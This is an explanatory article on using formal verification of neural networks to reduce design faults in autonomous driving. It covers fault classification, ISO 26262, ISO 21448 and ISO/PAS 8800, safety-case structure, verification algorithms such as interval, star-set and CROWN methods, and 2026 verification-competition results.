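# Formal reasoning about the generalisation of neural networks as a way to reduce design faults in autonomous driving

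## Design faults, hardware faults and software faults in a driving network

Autonomous vehicles use artificial neural networks to find lanes, detect other road users and choose manoeuvres. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than following a programmer's rules, so it can give a dangerous answer for a road scene unlike its examples even when the hardware and software work perfectly. Generalisation is how well a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Formal reasoning about generalisation is an attempt to prove part of how the network will behave on such inputs. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and an output that must never occur for any of them. A program called a formal reasoning engine, or verifier, then proves that the network never produces that output for those inputs, finds an input for which it does, or stops without an answer.

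Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, included such an engine in a safety argument for autonomous driving. Their open-source toolbox, from the Munich research institute fortiss, also contains tools for checking data, testing networks and monitoring them on the road. They report that a proprietary version helped to improve a highway-driving component developed by Audi. The toolbox targets faults that come from data and training. For the safety argument, they assume that the hardware and the ordinary software work correctly, so the argument's scope depends on which faults are classed as design faults rather than hardware or software faults.

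### One missed bend, three causes

Suppose a car reaches a right-hand bend on a motorway. The camera captures a clear image, but the network that estimates the lane's course returns "straight", and the car drifts across the line.

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance that stops the computer from carrying out its program correctly. For example, a memory cell that stores part of one of the network's numbers may flip from 0 to 1, so that every later calculation uses the altered number. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), which tests a battery-monitoring network with disturbed sensor values, lists electromagnetic disturbance and particle strikes among the usual causes. Engineers model a temporary fault as a flipped bit and a permanent one as a bit stuck at 0 or 1.

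A software fault is a mistake in the code, and every car with the same version has it, even if the chip is sound. For example, a programmer might set the wrong width scale in the routine that shrinks each picture to the size of the network's input. The routine would then squeeze the picture sideways, and the bend would come out almost straight.

A network can also get a tight right-hand bend wrong when its hardware and code work as built, because the training data contained no right-hand bend of that radius. This is a design fault, a flaw that enters through data, training or specification. A gap in the specification can cause the same error if nobody wrote down that the car has to handle tight bends and so nobody filmed any. As an example of such a root cause, Cheng and colleagues give an unexpected result of extrapolation between training examples that the network classifies correctly.

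The three kinds of failure look the same to a driver, but an engineer with a recording of the picture can often tell them apart by replaying it on a working computer. If the answer is now right, the hardware was at fault. If it is still wrong, the engineer can scale the picture correctly by hand and feed it straight to the network. A right answer then points to the scaling code, and a wrong one to the network's design, which a new chip or corrected code will not fix. Real cases can be harder to classify. For instance, a bug in the training program falls between a software fault and a design fault, because it produces bad weights that correct code later uses.

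Safety standards usually distinguish random hardware faults from "systematic" faults, which are mistakes people make during development, so a software bug counts as a design fault. Skoglund and colleagues likewise describe flaws introduced by the training data as systematic faults in the design of AI systems. Here "design fault" covers only faults in data, training and specification, because a proof about a network is supposed to help with these but does not address programming errors in the rest of the car.

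### What a network computes and where it can err

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. The first layer receives the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel, and the last one returns the answer. A neuron in between multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and hands on the sum. In many networks it hands on the sum only if it is positive, and otherwise zero. This rule has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit:

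y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x are the incoming numbers, the w are the weights and b is the constant. During training, a program runs the network on labelled examples (the training data) and adjusts the weights and constants in small steps so that its outputs move closer to the labels.

The code that carries out this arithmetic is short, and it is the same for a good network and a bad one. The difference is in the weights, of which there may be millions, so reading the code does not expose a design fault. The usual ways of testing code do not carry over well either. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, give the example of MC/DC, a measure from aviation software of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. Applied to a network, it can lead to a number of branches that grows exponentially with the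 number of neurons. A single layer of 256 neurons, each either active or at zero, has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, a number with 78 digits. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking at pairs or triples of neurons in a close-to-output layer, where they treat active neurons as signs that the network has detected some high-level feature of the scene.

The other approach is to go through the scenes themselves. The operational design domain of a driving system is the range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. In their toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues give a toy example with five conditions: weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny), day or night, inner or outer lane, a straight road or a bend to the left or right, and a dry or wet surface. These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, and six photographs from the A9 motorway near Munich cover 8.3% of them. A realistic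 list can easily have 40 conditions, and even with only two values each, full coverage would take 2⁴⁰ photographs, about a trillion.

Their solution is to require only that every *pair* of values from two different conditions appears somewhere in the data. The toy domain has 57 such pairs, and the six photographs contain 32 of them. The tool also suggests filming a right-hand bend on a cloudy night, in the inner lane on a dry road, which would add seven pairs. This kind of check could have caught the missing bend in the story above if somebody had listed bends as a condition and labelled the data accordingly. But a data set can contain all 57 pairs without one picture of a wet right-hand bend at night. Each combination of labels also stands for countless different pictures, so the network has to generalise inside its operational design domain as well as at the edges of it.

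How well it does so can take the form of a single number. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the generalisation error of a classifying network as a sum over all possible inputs x:

G = Σ O(x) · e(x)

O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the network errs on x and 0 otherwise. G is the probability that the network errs on the next input. Bensalem and colleagues point out that G matches a quantity safety engineers already use, the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

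If bends of the missing kind make up one picture in ten thousand, and the network errs only on those, then G is 0.0001. If the same car drives on a mountain pass, where such bends are more common, G rises even though the network's weights are unchanged. G therefore depends on both the network and the roads it drives on. To estimate G well from a measured error rate, testers have to know O(x), or at least draw test pictures according to it.

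G also doesn't reflect the consequences of errors, since every error counts as 1. In their metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues propose weighting errors by severity, with the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for empty background and only a light one for the reverse, which may cause nothing worse than needless braking. Unlike G, the statement that a verifier proves concerns a particular forbidden output and contains no probabilities, so an input that violates it counts however rarely it occurs. A network with a tiny generalisation error can therefore fail the proof, and one that passes can still make many errors of other kinds.

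Bensalem and colleagues go on to split G into three parts, which helps in placing a design fault:

G = (G − G_best) + (G_best − G_min) + G_min

G_best is the lowest error that a network of the same architecture could reach with any weights, and G_min is the lowest that any classifier could reach. The first bracket is the estimation error, which better training could remove. The missing bend would normally add to this error. The second bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of architecture. The remaining term is the Bayes error, which exists where the right answer is unsettled, such as when two people label the same picture differently. Training cannot remove it, but better collection and preparation of data can.

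### Which standard covers which fault

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the work among three documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which electronics or software fail to behave as their developers intended. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe its second edition (2018) as the baseline for production vehicles. In a blog post, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certifier UL did not expect the third edition before 2027. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, in which limited performance or incomplete specification causes a hazard without any malfunction. It expressly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial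 intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in road vehicles, adapting ISO 26262 for their malfunctions and extending ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in their first edition, and ISO lists them as due for revision.

The standards divide the missed-bend example fairly cleanly. The hardware side of ISO 26262 covers the flipped memory bit, although ISO/PAS 8800 also includes random hardware errors of AI elements in its scope. ISO 26262 also covers the scaling routine because, as Skoglund and colleagues explain, a pre-processing component that is not itself an AI model stays under that standard even when it is part of an AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained network, and ISO 21448 also applies when the function depends on cameras. In ISO 21448's terms, the missing training data led to a performance insufficiency, and the bend was the triggering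 condition that turned it into a hazard.

The standards are much more specific about malfunction than about insufficiency. Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous their work has to be. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI, ISO concedes that applications vary too widely and the technology moves too fast for detailed requirements, and it concentrates on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 also presupposes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level-3 systems, in which the car drives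 itself but a human has to take over on request. The Audi component on which engineers used the toolbox was a level-3 system.

### The safety argument in nn-dependability-kit

With so few fixed requirements, engineers rely heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal (G) is a claim. A strategy (S) explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A solution (Sn) refers to a piece of evidence, and an assumption (A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

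Cheng and colleagues' diagram starts from goal G1, that the neural network functions correctly. Assumptions A1 and A2 are that no software or hardware faults appear. Strategy S1 then divides G1 by the phases of the network's life cycle, on the reasoning that the network is correct if each phase was done correctly.

| Phase | What has to hold | Evidence from the toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation (G2) | Labels are correct (G6); the data cover all operating scenarios (G7) | Coverage of pairs of conditions, with proposals for missing cases (Sn1, Sn2) |
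| Training and validation (G3) | The network is right often enough (G8), also in each operating scenario taken separately (G9); engineers understand its decisions (G10) | For camera networks, checks on which parts of a picture the decision depends on (Sn5, Sn6) |
| Testing and generalisation (G4) | The network withstands known disturbances such as haze or noise (G11); it behaves as specified (G12) | Ordinary performance figures (Sn7), loss of performance under disturbance (Sn8), formal verification (Sn9) |
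| Operation (G5) | The system warns when a decision lacks support from similar training data | A runtime monitor, which checks the network's internal values during driving (Sn10) |

Cheng and colleagues call the diagram simplified and possibly incomplete, and offer it as a basis for others to extend. Its top claim is about a network, not a car. This difference is central to AMLAS, later guidance for machine-learning components. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), AMLAS holds that a safety argument for such a component is meaningful only within the wider system and the setting where that system operates.

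Formal verification is thus one branch of many. Solution Sn9 supports goal G12 and depends on assumption A3, that engineers can specify their domain knowledge formally. Sometimes they can, as with a network in the toolbox's examples that picks which of up to ten detected vehicles an adaptive cruise control should follow. If only eight vehicles are present, it must not pick number nine or ten, a requirement that is easy to state in numbers. But nobody has a formula that defines "the picture shows a right-hand bend" in terms of pixels. If A3 fails for a requirement, there is nothing for the verifier to prove, and G12 loses its formal evidence, though the other branches are unaffected. Skoglund and colleagues are more pessimistic, and hold that most AI models are too opaque for formal methods to establish that they meet their safety requirements.

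A1 and A2 apply more widely than A3. In Goal Structuring Notation, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument below that claim, so everything in the table depends on A1 and A2, including the proof. The verifier checks the weights stored in a file. If a bit flips in the car's memory, the car runs a slightly different network, for which the proof may not hold. If the scaling routine squeezes the image, the network still has the proven property, but its output describes the distorted road in the image rather than the real one.

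It is still legitimate to make these assumptions. Engineers have long experience with both kinds of fault, and Bensalem and colleagues, including Cheng, who also worked on the toolbox, give a reason for treating them separately. Hardware and conventional software have clear specifications, which makes extremely high reliability possible, though far from easy, while for learned models they consider it unlikely. But assuming something does not show that it is true. That is left to the people who apply ISO 26262 to the chips and the code, and the top-level claim can be no better supported than the evidence they provide. The notation uses a hollow diamond to mark a claim that the author has left undeveloped, so readers can see that support is missing, but it has no such mark for an assumption, which is easy to overlook.

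Splitting the argument across two documents from two teams can also hide circular reasoning. SCSC forbids arguments in which a goal ends up supporting itself, but a reviewer can check for this more easily within one diagram than across two documents. If the hardware team settles for lighter memory protection because the network is supposed to tolerate small errors in its weights, while the network team has assumed that such errors do not occur, each team is relying on the other to deal with the errors.

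## How a formal reasoning engine proves a statement about a network

To obtain formal evidence for such a safety argument, an engineer gives the verifier a query with three parts: a trained network N, an input condition P and a risk condition Q. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the verifier's task as a search for an input x that satisfies

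P(x) and Q(N(x))

P describes the inputs under consideration, and Q describes the forbidden outputs. In the adaptive-cruise-control example, P would be the condition that only eight vehicles are present, and Q the condition that the network picks vehicle nine or ten.

An x of this kind is a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. Researchers usually label a counterexample SAT, for "satisfiable", and a proof UNSAT, so UNSAT is the result the engineer hopes for. Amir and colleagues list only these two answers, but verifiers often return "unknown" because they ran out of time or memory or because the method was too coarse. An "unknown" result is not evidence for or against the network.

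A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. According to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Soundness is more important for a safety case, because a false proof hides a design fault while appearing to be the strongest evidence in the file, whereas anyone can see that an "unknown" leaves a claim unsupported.

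A counterexample is also easier for an engineer to check than a proof. The engineer only has to run the network once on the input and look at the output. A proof usually covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of runs can confirm it, and the engineer has to trust the verifier.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

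h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

If the inputs were two sensors' readings of the same distance, y would be the gap between the readings. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. P is the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and Q is the condition that y is greater than 1.5.

The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation because it contains every value y can take and some it cannot. The calculation is sound, but the range includes values above 1.5, so the answer is "unknown". The range is too wide because the method assumes h₁ and h₂ can both be large at once. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and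 h₂ is then 0.

One remedy is to split the problem by which neuron is active. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y is at most 0.8, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

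Another remedy is to split the inputs. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, intervals give h₁ at most 0.5 and h₂ at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half of x₁'s range, which proves the property, though the bound only just meets the limit. Halving the range of x₂ as well gives four squares, and the interval bound on y falls to 1 in each. This takes little computation with two inputs, but the motorway network described below has 84, and halving every range once would produce 2⁸⁴ boxes, or about 2 × 10²⁵.

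### Tighter shapes

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so it helps to start from a tighter over-approximation. In the toy network, the inputs to the ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. Interval bounds allow every pair (z₁, z₂) in a square with sides of length 2, but the pairs that can actually occur all lie on one diagonal, since z₂ = −z₁.

An octagon adds bounds on the sum and the difference of every pair of values. (With two values, the resulting shape has up to eight sides, hence the name.) Here the octagon includes z₁ + z₂ = 0, so at most one of the two can be positive, and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The next octagon can include this bound too, because it is on a sum of two values, so the proof succeeds without splitting the inputs. The drawback is that there are many pairs to track, 32,640 for a layer of 256 neurons, and an octagon still misses relations that involve three or more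 values.

A star set can express relations among any number of values. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central point, the v are directions, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far the set extends along them (this P is a matrix, unrelated to the input condition). In the toy network, a single direction, (1, −1), with α between −1 and 1, describes the diagonal exactly. Weighted sums turn a star set exactly into another star set, so only the ReLUs need special handling. An exact method splits the set at each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and an approximate one encloses the result in a single larger star.

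Tumlin and colleagues ran methods of different precision on the same 20 queries from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The three star-set methods came from their own tool, NNV3, and the interval method came from a commercial MathWorks library.

| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
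| Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 s |
| Star sets, strongly relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| Star sets, approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| Star sets, exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |

The interval method proved none of the properties, as in the toy example. Only the exact method never returned "unknown", but it proved fewer properties than the approximate method because nine queries reached the 900-second limit. A good enough approximation can therefore be more useful than an exact calculation that doesn't finish. The exact method's mean time evidently excludes the nine queries that timed out.

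### From cases to branch and bound

The case split in the toy network can also take the form of a set of equations and inequalities for a general-purpose optimiser. Let z be the sum that goes into a ReLU and h the value that comes out, and suppose that z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable d that may only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·d

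h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d is 1, the last line and h ≥ z force h = z, and the neuron is active. If d is 0, the third line and h ≥ 0 force h = 0, and the neuron is off. Engineers call this a mixed-integer encoding because it combines ordinary numbers with whole-number choices. The optimiser then looks for the largest y that satisfies all the inequalities. The toy network has four combinations of d₁ and d₂. Both can be 1, or both 0, only where x₁ = x₂, which makes y zero. Each of the other two combinations gives y at most 1.

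A neuron needs no such variable if its z is certain to be positive or certain to be negative. Each undecided neuron, for which l is below zero and u is above it, adds a choice between two cases. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so each one can double the work, and thirty allow about a billion combinations. Tighter bounds on z help by narrowing the final range and by deciding neurons in advance.

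Linear bound propagation avoids the choices altogether, at the price of some precision. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities allow h to rise no higher than a straight line:

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

Any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on h. The CROWN method replaces each undecided ReLU with an upper and a lower line, then substitutes backwards through the layers until the output's bounds depend only on the inputs. In the toy network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂ and gives y ≤ 1 in one pass, without splitting into cases.

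CROWN's bound can also be loose. Suppose the output were instead the difference between two identical neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is always zero. To bound it from above, CROWN has to use the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, which gives (z + 1)/2 − a·z, where z = x₁ − x₂. Even with the best slope, a = ½, the bound is ½ rather than 0. A refinement named α-CROWN searches for the best slopes, but no slope gives a tighter bound in this example. Splitting on whether z is positive gives the exact bound of 0, because CROWN can then represent both neurons exactly in each case.

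Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they exclude the forbidden output, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, either on an undecided neuron or on the range of an input, and computes new bounds for each half. It drops every half in which the forbidden output is impossible and splits the others again. Along the way it also tests concrete inputs in case one of them is a counterexample. In the worst case it must still check all 2ᵏ combinations, but one good bound can rule out many of them at once.

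α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development the University of Illinois leads, works in this way on graphics processors, which can bound many subproblems in parallel. The β stands for a technique that feeds the condition from each split back into the linear bounds. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools in this year's competition were again of this type. PyRAT splits on inputs when the problem is small and on neurons when a ReLU network is large, in line with the arithmetic about the 2⁸⁴ boxes.

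Results from the same competition show how much branching adds. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain program that looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. On the full ACAS Xu query set, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a set of malware classifiers, the scores were 120 and 121, so for some networks the linear bounds are nearly always enough.

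### The highway motion predictor of 2017

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes an early application of the mixed-integer encoding to driving, using a network that suggests how a car on a motorway should move next. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own recent speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the state of the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

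The requirement was that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when there is a vehicle on the car's left. More precisely, the mean of the suggested distribution had to stay below a threshold. The team first made sure that the training data contained no such manoeuvre, then used the optimiser to search for the largest leftward velocity that the network could suggest for any input with a vehicle on that side. They did this for networks of several sizes. A label such as 4×10 presumably stands for four layers of ten neurons each.

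| Network | Largest sideways velocity with a vehicle on that side (m/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10 | 0.69 | 5.4 s |
| 4×20 | 0.47 | 549 s |
| 4×25 | 2.11 | 28 s |
| 4×40 | 1.96 | 646 s |
| 4×50 | 1.73 | 13,351 s |
| 4×60 | not found | time-out |
| 4×60, limit of 3 m/s only | proved never above 3 | 11,060 s |

Cheng and colleagues trained the networks on the same data and were surprised that some did not meet the safety property. Clean data had not been enough to rule out a design fault. The figures partly support this. The 4×25 network can suggest a sideways velocity of 2.11 m/s, more than four times the 4×20 network's maximum, and at that speed a car crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in under two seconds. But the paper doesn't state the threshold for passing. Every maximum in the table is below 3 m/s, the only limit the paper mentions, so a reader cannot tell which networks failed.

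The 4×50 network had five times as many neurons as the 4×10 network but took about 2,500 times as long, nearly four hours instead of seconds. This increase is steep, but far smaller than a doubling for each of the 160 extra neurons. The time also did not rise steadily with size, and the 4×25 network took a twentieth of the time of the smaller 4×20. The worst-case time depends on the number of neurons, but the weights determine how many neurons are undecided and how quickly the optimiser can discard combinations.

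For the 4×60 network, the optimiser failed to find the maximum but proved the limit of 3 m/s in about three hours. Proving a limit, which is normally all a safety requirement needs, is easier because the optimiser can discard any group of cases as soon as that group's upper bound falls below 3. To find the maximum, it has to keep going until the overall upper bound meets a value that the network actually reaches.

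### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks allow a rough comparison with those times. Each has 300 neurons, somewhat more than the 4×60 predictor, but only five inputs. When researchers first verified them in 2017, some queries took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck each solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds.

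Thirteen tools took part in the competition. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. They awarded ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for an "unknown" or a time-out, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. They scaled the points so that every set of queries counted equally. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points, as it had in 2025, followed by Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726) and NNV (1,150). Developers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months.

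The main track contained 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. PyRAT answered 79%, NNV 59% and the plain SuperSimple 46%. These percentages slightly overstate the tools' abilities, because nearly a third of the queries concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN answered all of those, and without them its share is 91%. The choice of queries may also favour α,β-CROWN, the winner, to some extent, because its team proposed several of the query sets. The teams may also tune their tools to each set.

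The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 queries. Transformers rely on attention, which multiplies computed values with each other, and straight lines fit such products less well than they fit a ReLU. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries also allowed only one pixel to change, whereas every transformer query allowed all the pixels to change and came from a selection that excluded easy cases.

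Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen did this with six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It timed out on 5% of them overall, and on 14% for the worst network. The training also reduced accuracy. On one standard set of small pictures, the networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 84% to 85% of unaltered pictures correctly, while those trained for 8 levels got only about 57% right. A car maker could hardly accept that loss in a perception network to obtain more proofs.

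### Driving-related networks

Five of the query sets in the 2026 competition have to do with driving. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of road images with a vehicle ahead, joined to a distance estimator | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
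| Traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB) | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The tool answered 93% of these queries, but an answer supports the network only when it is a proof. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. These networks use only +1 and −1 as weights, which suits them to small, low-power computers, and the best of them recognises 96% of the signs in a German test set. The 45 queries let every pixel in a picture of a sign vary by a small amount, in five steps of increasing size, and in at least 36 of them some variation changes the network's classification. Accuracy on the test set therefore gave little indication of how these networks classify pictures that differ slightly from the test pictures.

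The object detector did much better, but its property is modest. If the change to the picture stays within the given bound, at least one of the detector's boxes must still find the same object. The detector is also a much reduced version of YOLOv2. The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed this set, replaced its main part with a far smaller network to make verification simpler. The pictures are 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera delivers about 370 times as many pixels, so these results are still far from verifying a perception network that reads a full camera image.

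Most of the camera queries also check only that small changes to pixel brightness in an existing picture do no harm. They do not cover a new bend or a new lorry. The image generator is meant to cover a wider range of scenes. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, so a range of inputs represents a range of scenes. With only five inputs, verification remains feasible even though the larger of these networks have up to 68 million parameters. The proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, which are 32 or 64 pixels wide. Engineers can also avoid reasoning about pixels by verifying only the late layers of a network.

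A tool cannot verify some kinds of network because it lacks a method for them. In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues extended NNV to graph networks, to networks that take time series of varying length, and to the three-dimensional convolutions that process video. Video matters for driving, but the demonstration was small. On four-frame clips of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved seven of ten cases and left the other three unknown. It does not yet support attention. For networks too large for its sound methods, it can sample inputs and give a probability instead of a proof. They tried this on three of the 72 object-detector queries, and each took around two minutes.

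### Wrong answers

A verifier is itself a complicated program, and in the main track eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, a newcomer, did so 955 times, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox twice, and CORA and α,β-CROWN once each. The other five tools, PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, n2v and Bright, had no such results.

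SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports a proof if the outputs it has computed stay clear of the forbidden range. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox correctly answered all 60 queries in a set about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. On the road-image generator, it answered 19 queries correctly and two wrongly.

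For most queries, nobody knows the true answer beforehand. If tools disagree, the organisers check the counterexample, and a valid one refutes the claimed proof. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample, so the count of wrong answers is a minimum. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it finished tenth overall and made mistakes on other queries. This result may be a real advance, but the people who selected these queries had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

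Two other sets deal with this directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and CORA's only error and all of SuperSimple's errors occurred on that set. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid so that the usual search methods would miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45, while SuperSimple, which searches by following the slope of the network's output, a standard way to attack networks, found none. An engineer relying on that search alone would have seen no sign that anything was wrong, which is a strong reason to attempt a proof.

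The leading tools sometimes disagree. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 cruise-control queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. PyRAT and Vibecheck must therefore each have reported a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. No tool lost points for the disagreement, presumably because of a new rule on rounding tolerances.

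Checking a result with a second tool is useful, but both tools can make the same mistake, particularly if they use the same library for their bounds, as α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple do. It would be safer for the verifier to write out its proof step by step, so that a much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition, which so far requires evidence only for counterexamples.

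## The case for proof over the region covered by the training data

The number of possible one-megapixel greyscale pictures with 256 brightness levels has about 2.4 million digits, so nobody can list all the road scenes among them and test a network on each. Between 2018 and 2020, Chih-Hong Cheng, Chung-Hao Huang, Georg Nührenberg and colleagues at fortiss, Audi and the car-parts supplier DENSO developed a way to reason about unseen pictures without listing them. The network reduces each picture to a modest set of numbers in a layer close to the output. Engineers can define a region that contains the numbers produced by the training pictures and prove that nothing inside it leads to a dangerous output. During driving, a runtime monitor warns whenever a new picture's numbers fall outside that region.

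If the engineers have captured the input condition correctly, a successful proof means that every picture the camera could deliver either leads to a permitted output or sets off a warning. Unlike the generalisation error G, this statement contains no probabilities and does not depend on which roads the car uses. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) consider this an advantage for certification, because the test data will very probably differ from what cars meet on the road.

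nn-dependability-kit contains a tool for each half of the argument. Its verifier narrows the range of each neuron with intervals or octagons and leaves the rest to an exact solver. This suits the cruise-control network, whose inputs are boxes around vehicles and data about the lane, which an engineer can describe in numbers. A network that reads camera pictures needs another step.

### Cutting the network near its output

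*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) took that step for networks that compute a quantity for steering the car, such as the next point to drive to, from a picture without first listing the objects in view. Its example of a requirement is that the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Such networks can have millions of neurons, and again no formula expresses the input condition, a strong bend to the right, in terms of pixels. If every pixel may take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are pictures without texture, unlike anything a camera records.

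The team therefore cut the network at a close-to-output layer. If f stands for everything up to the cut and g for the rest, then

N(x) = g(f(x))

The verifier analyses only g and treats the values v = f(x) as its inputs. If g has a few layers with few neurons, the exact methods of the previous section can handle it, however large f is.

Two lemmas explain why the verifier can leave out f and remain sound. According to Lemma 1, if no set of numbers v makes g(v) meet the risk condition, then no picture does either, because f turns every picture into some v. Like any over-approximation, this approach leaves some true properties unproved. Lemma 2 lets the verifier check only a set S that contains f(x) for every possible picture x. Computing bounds through the early layers can supply such a set.

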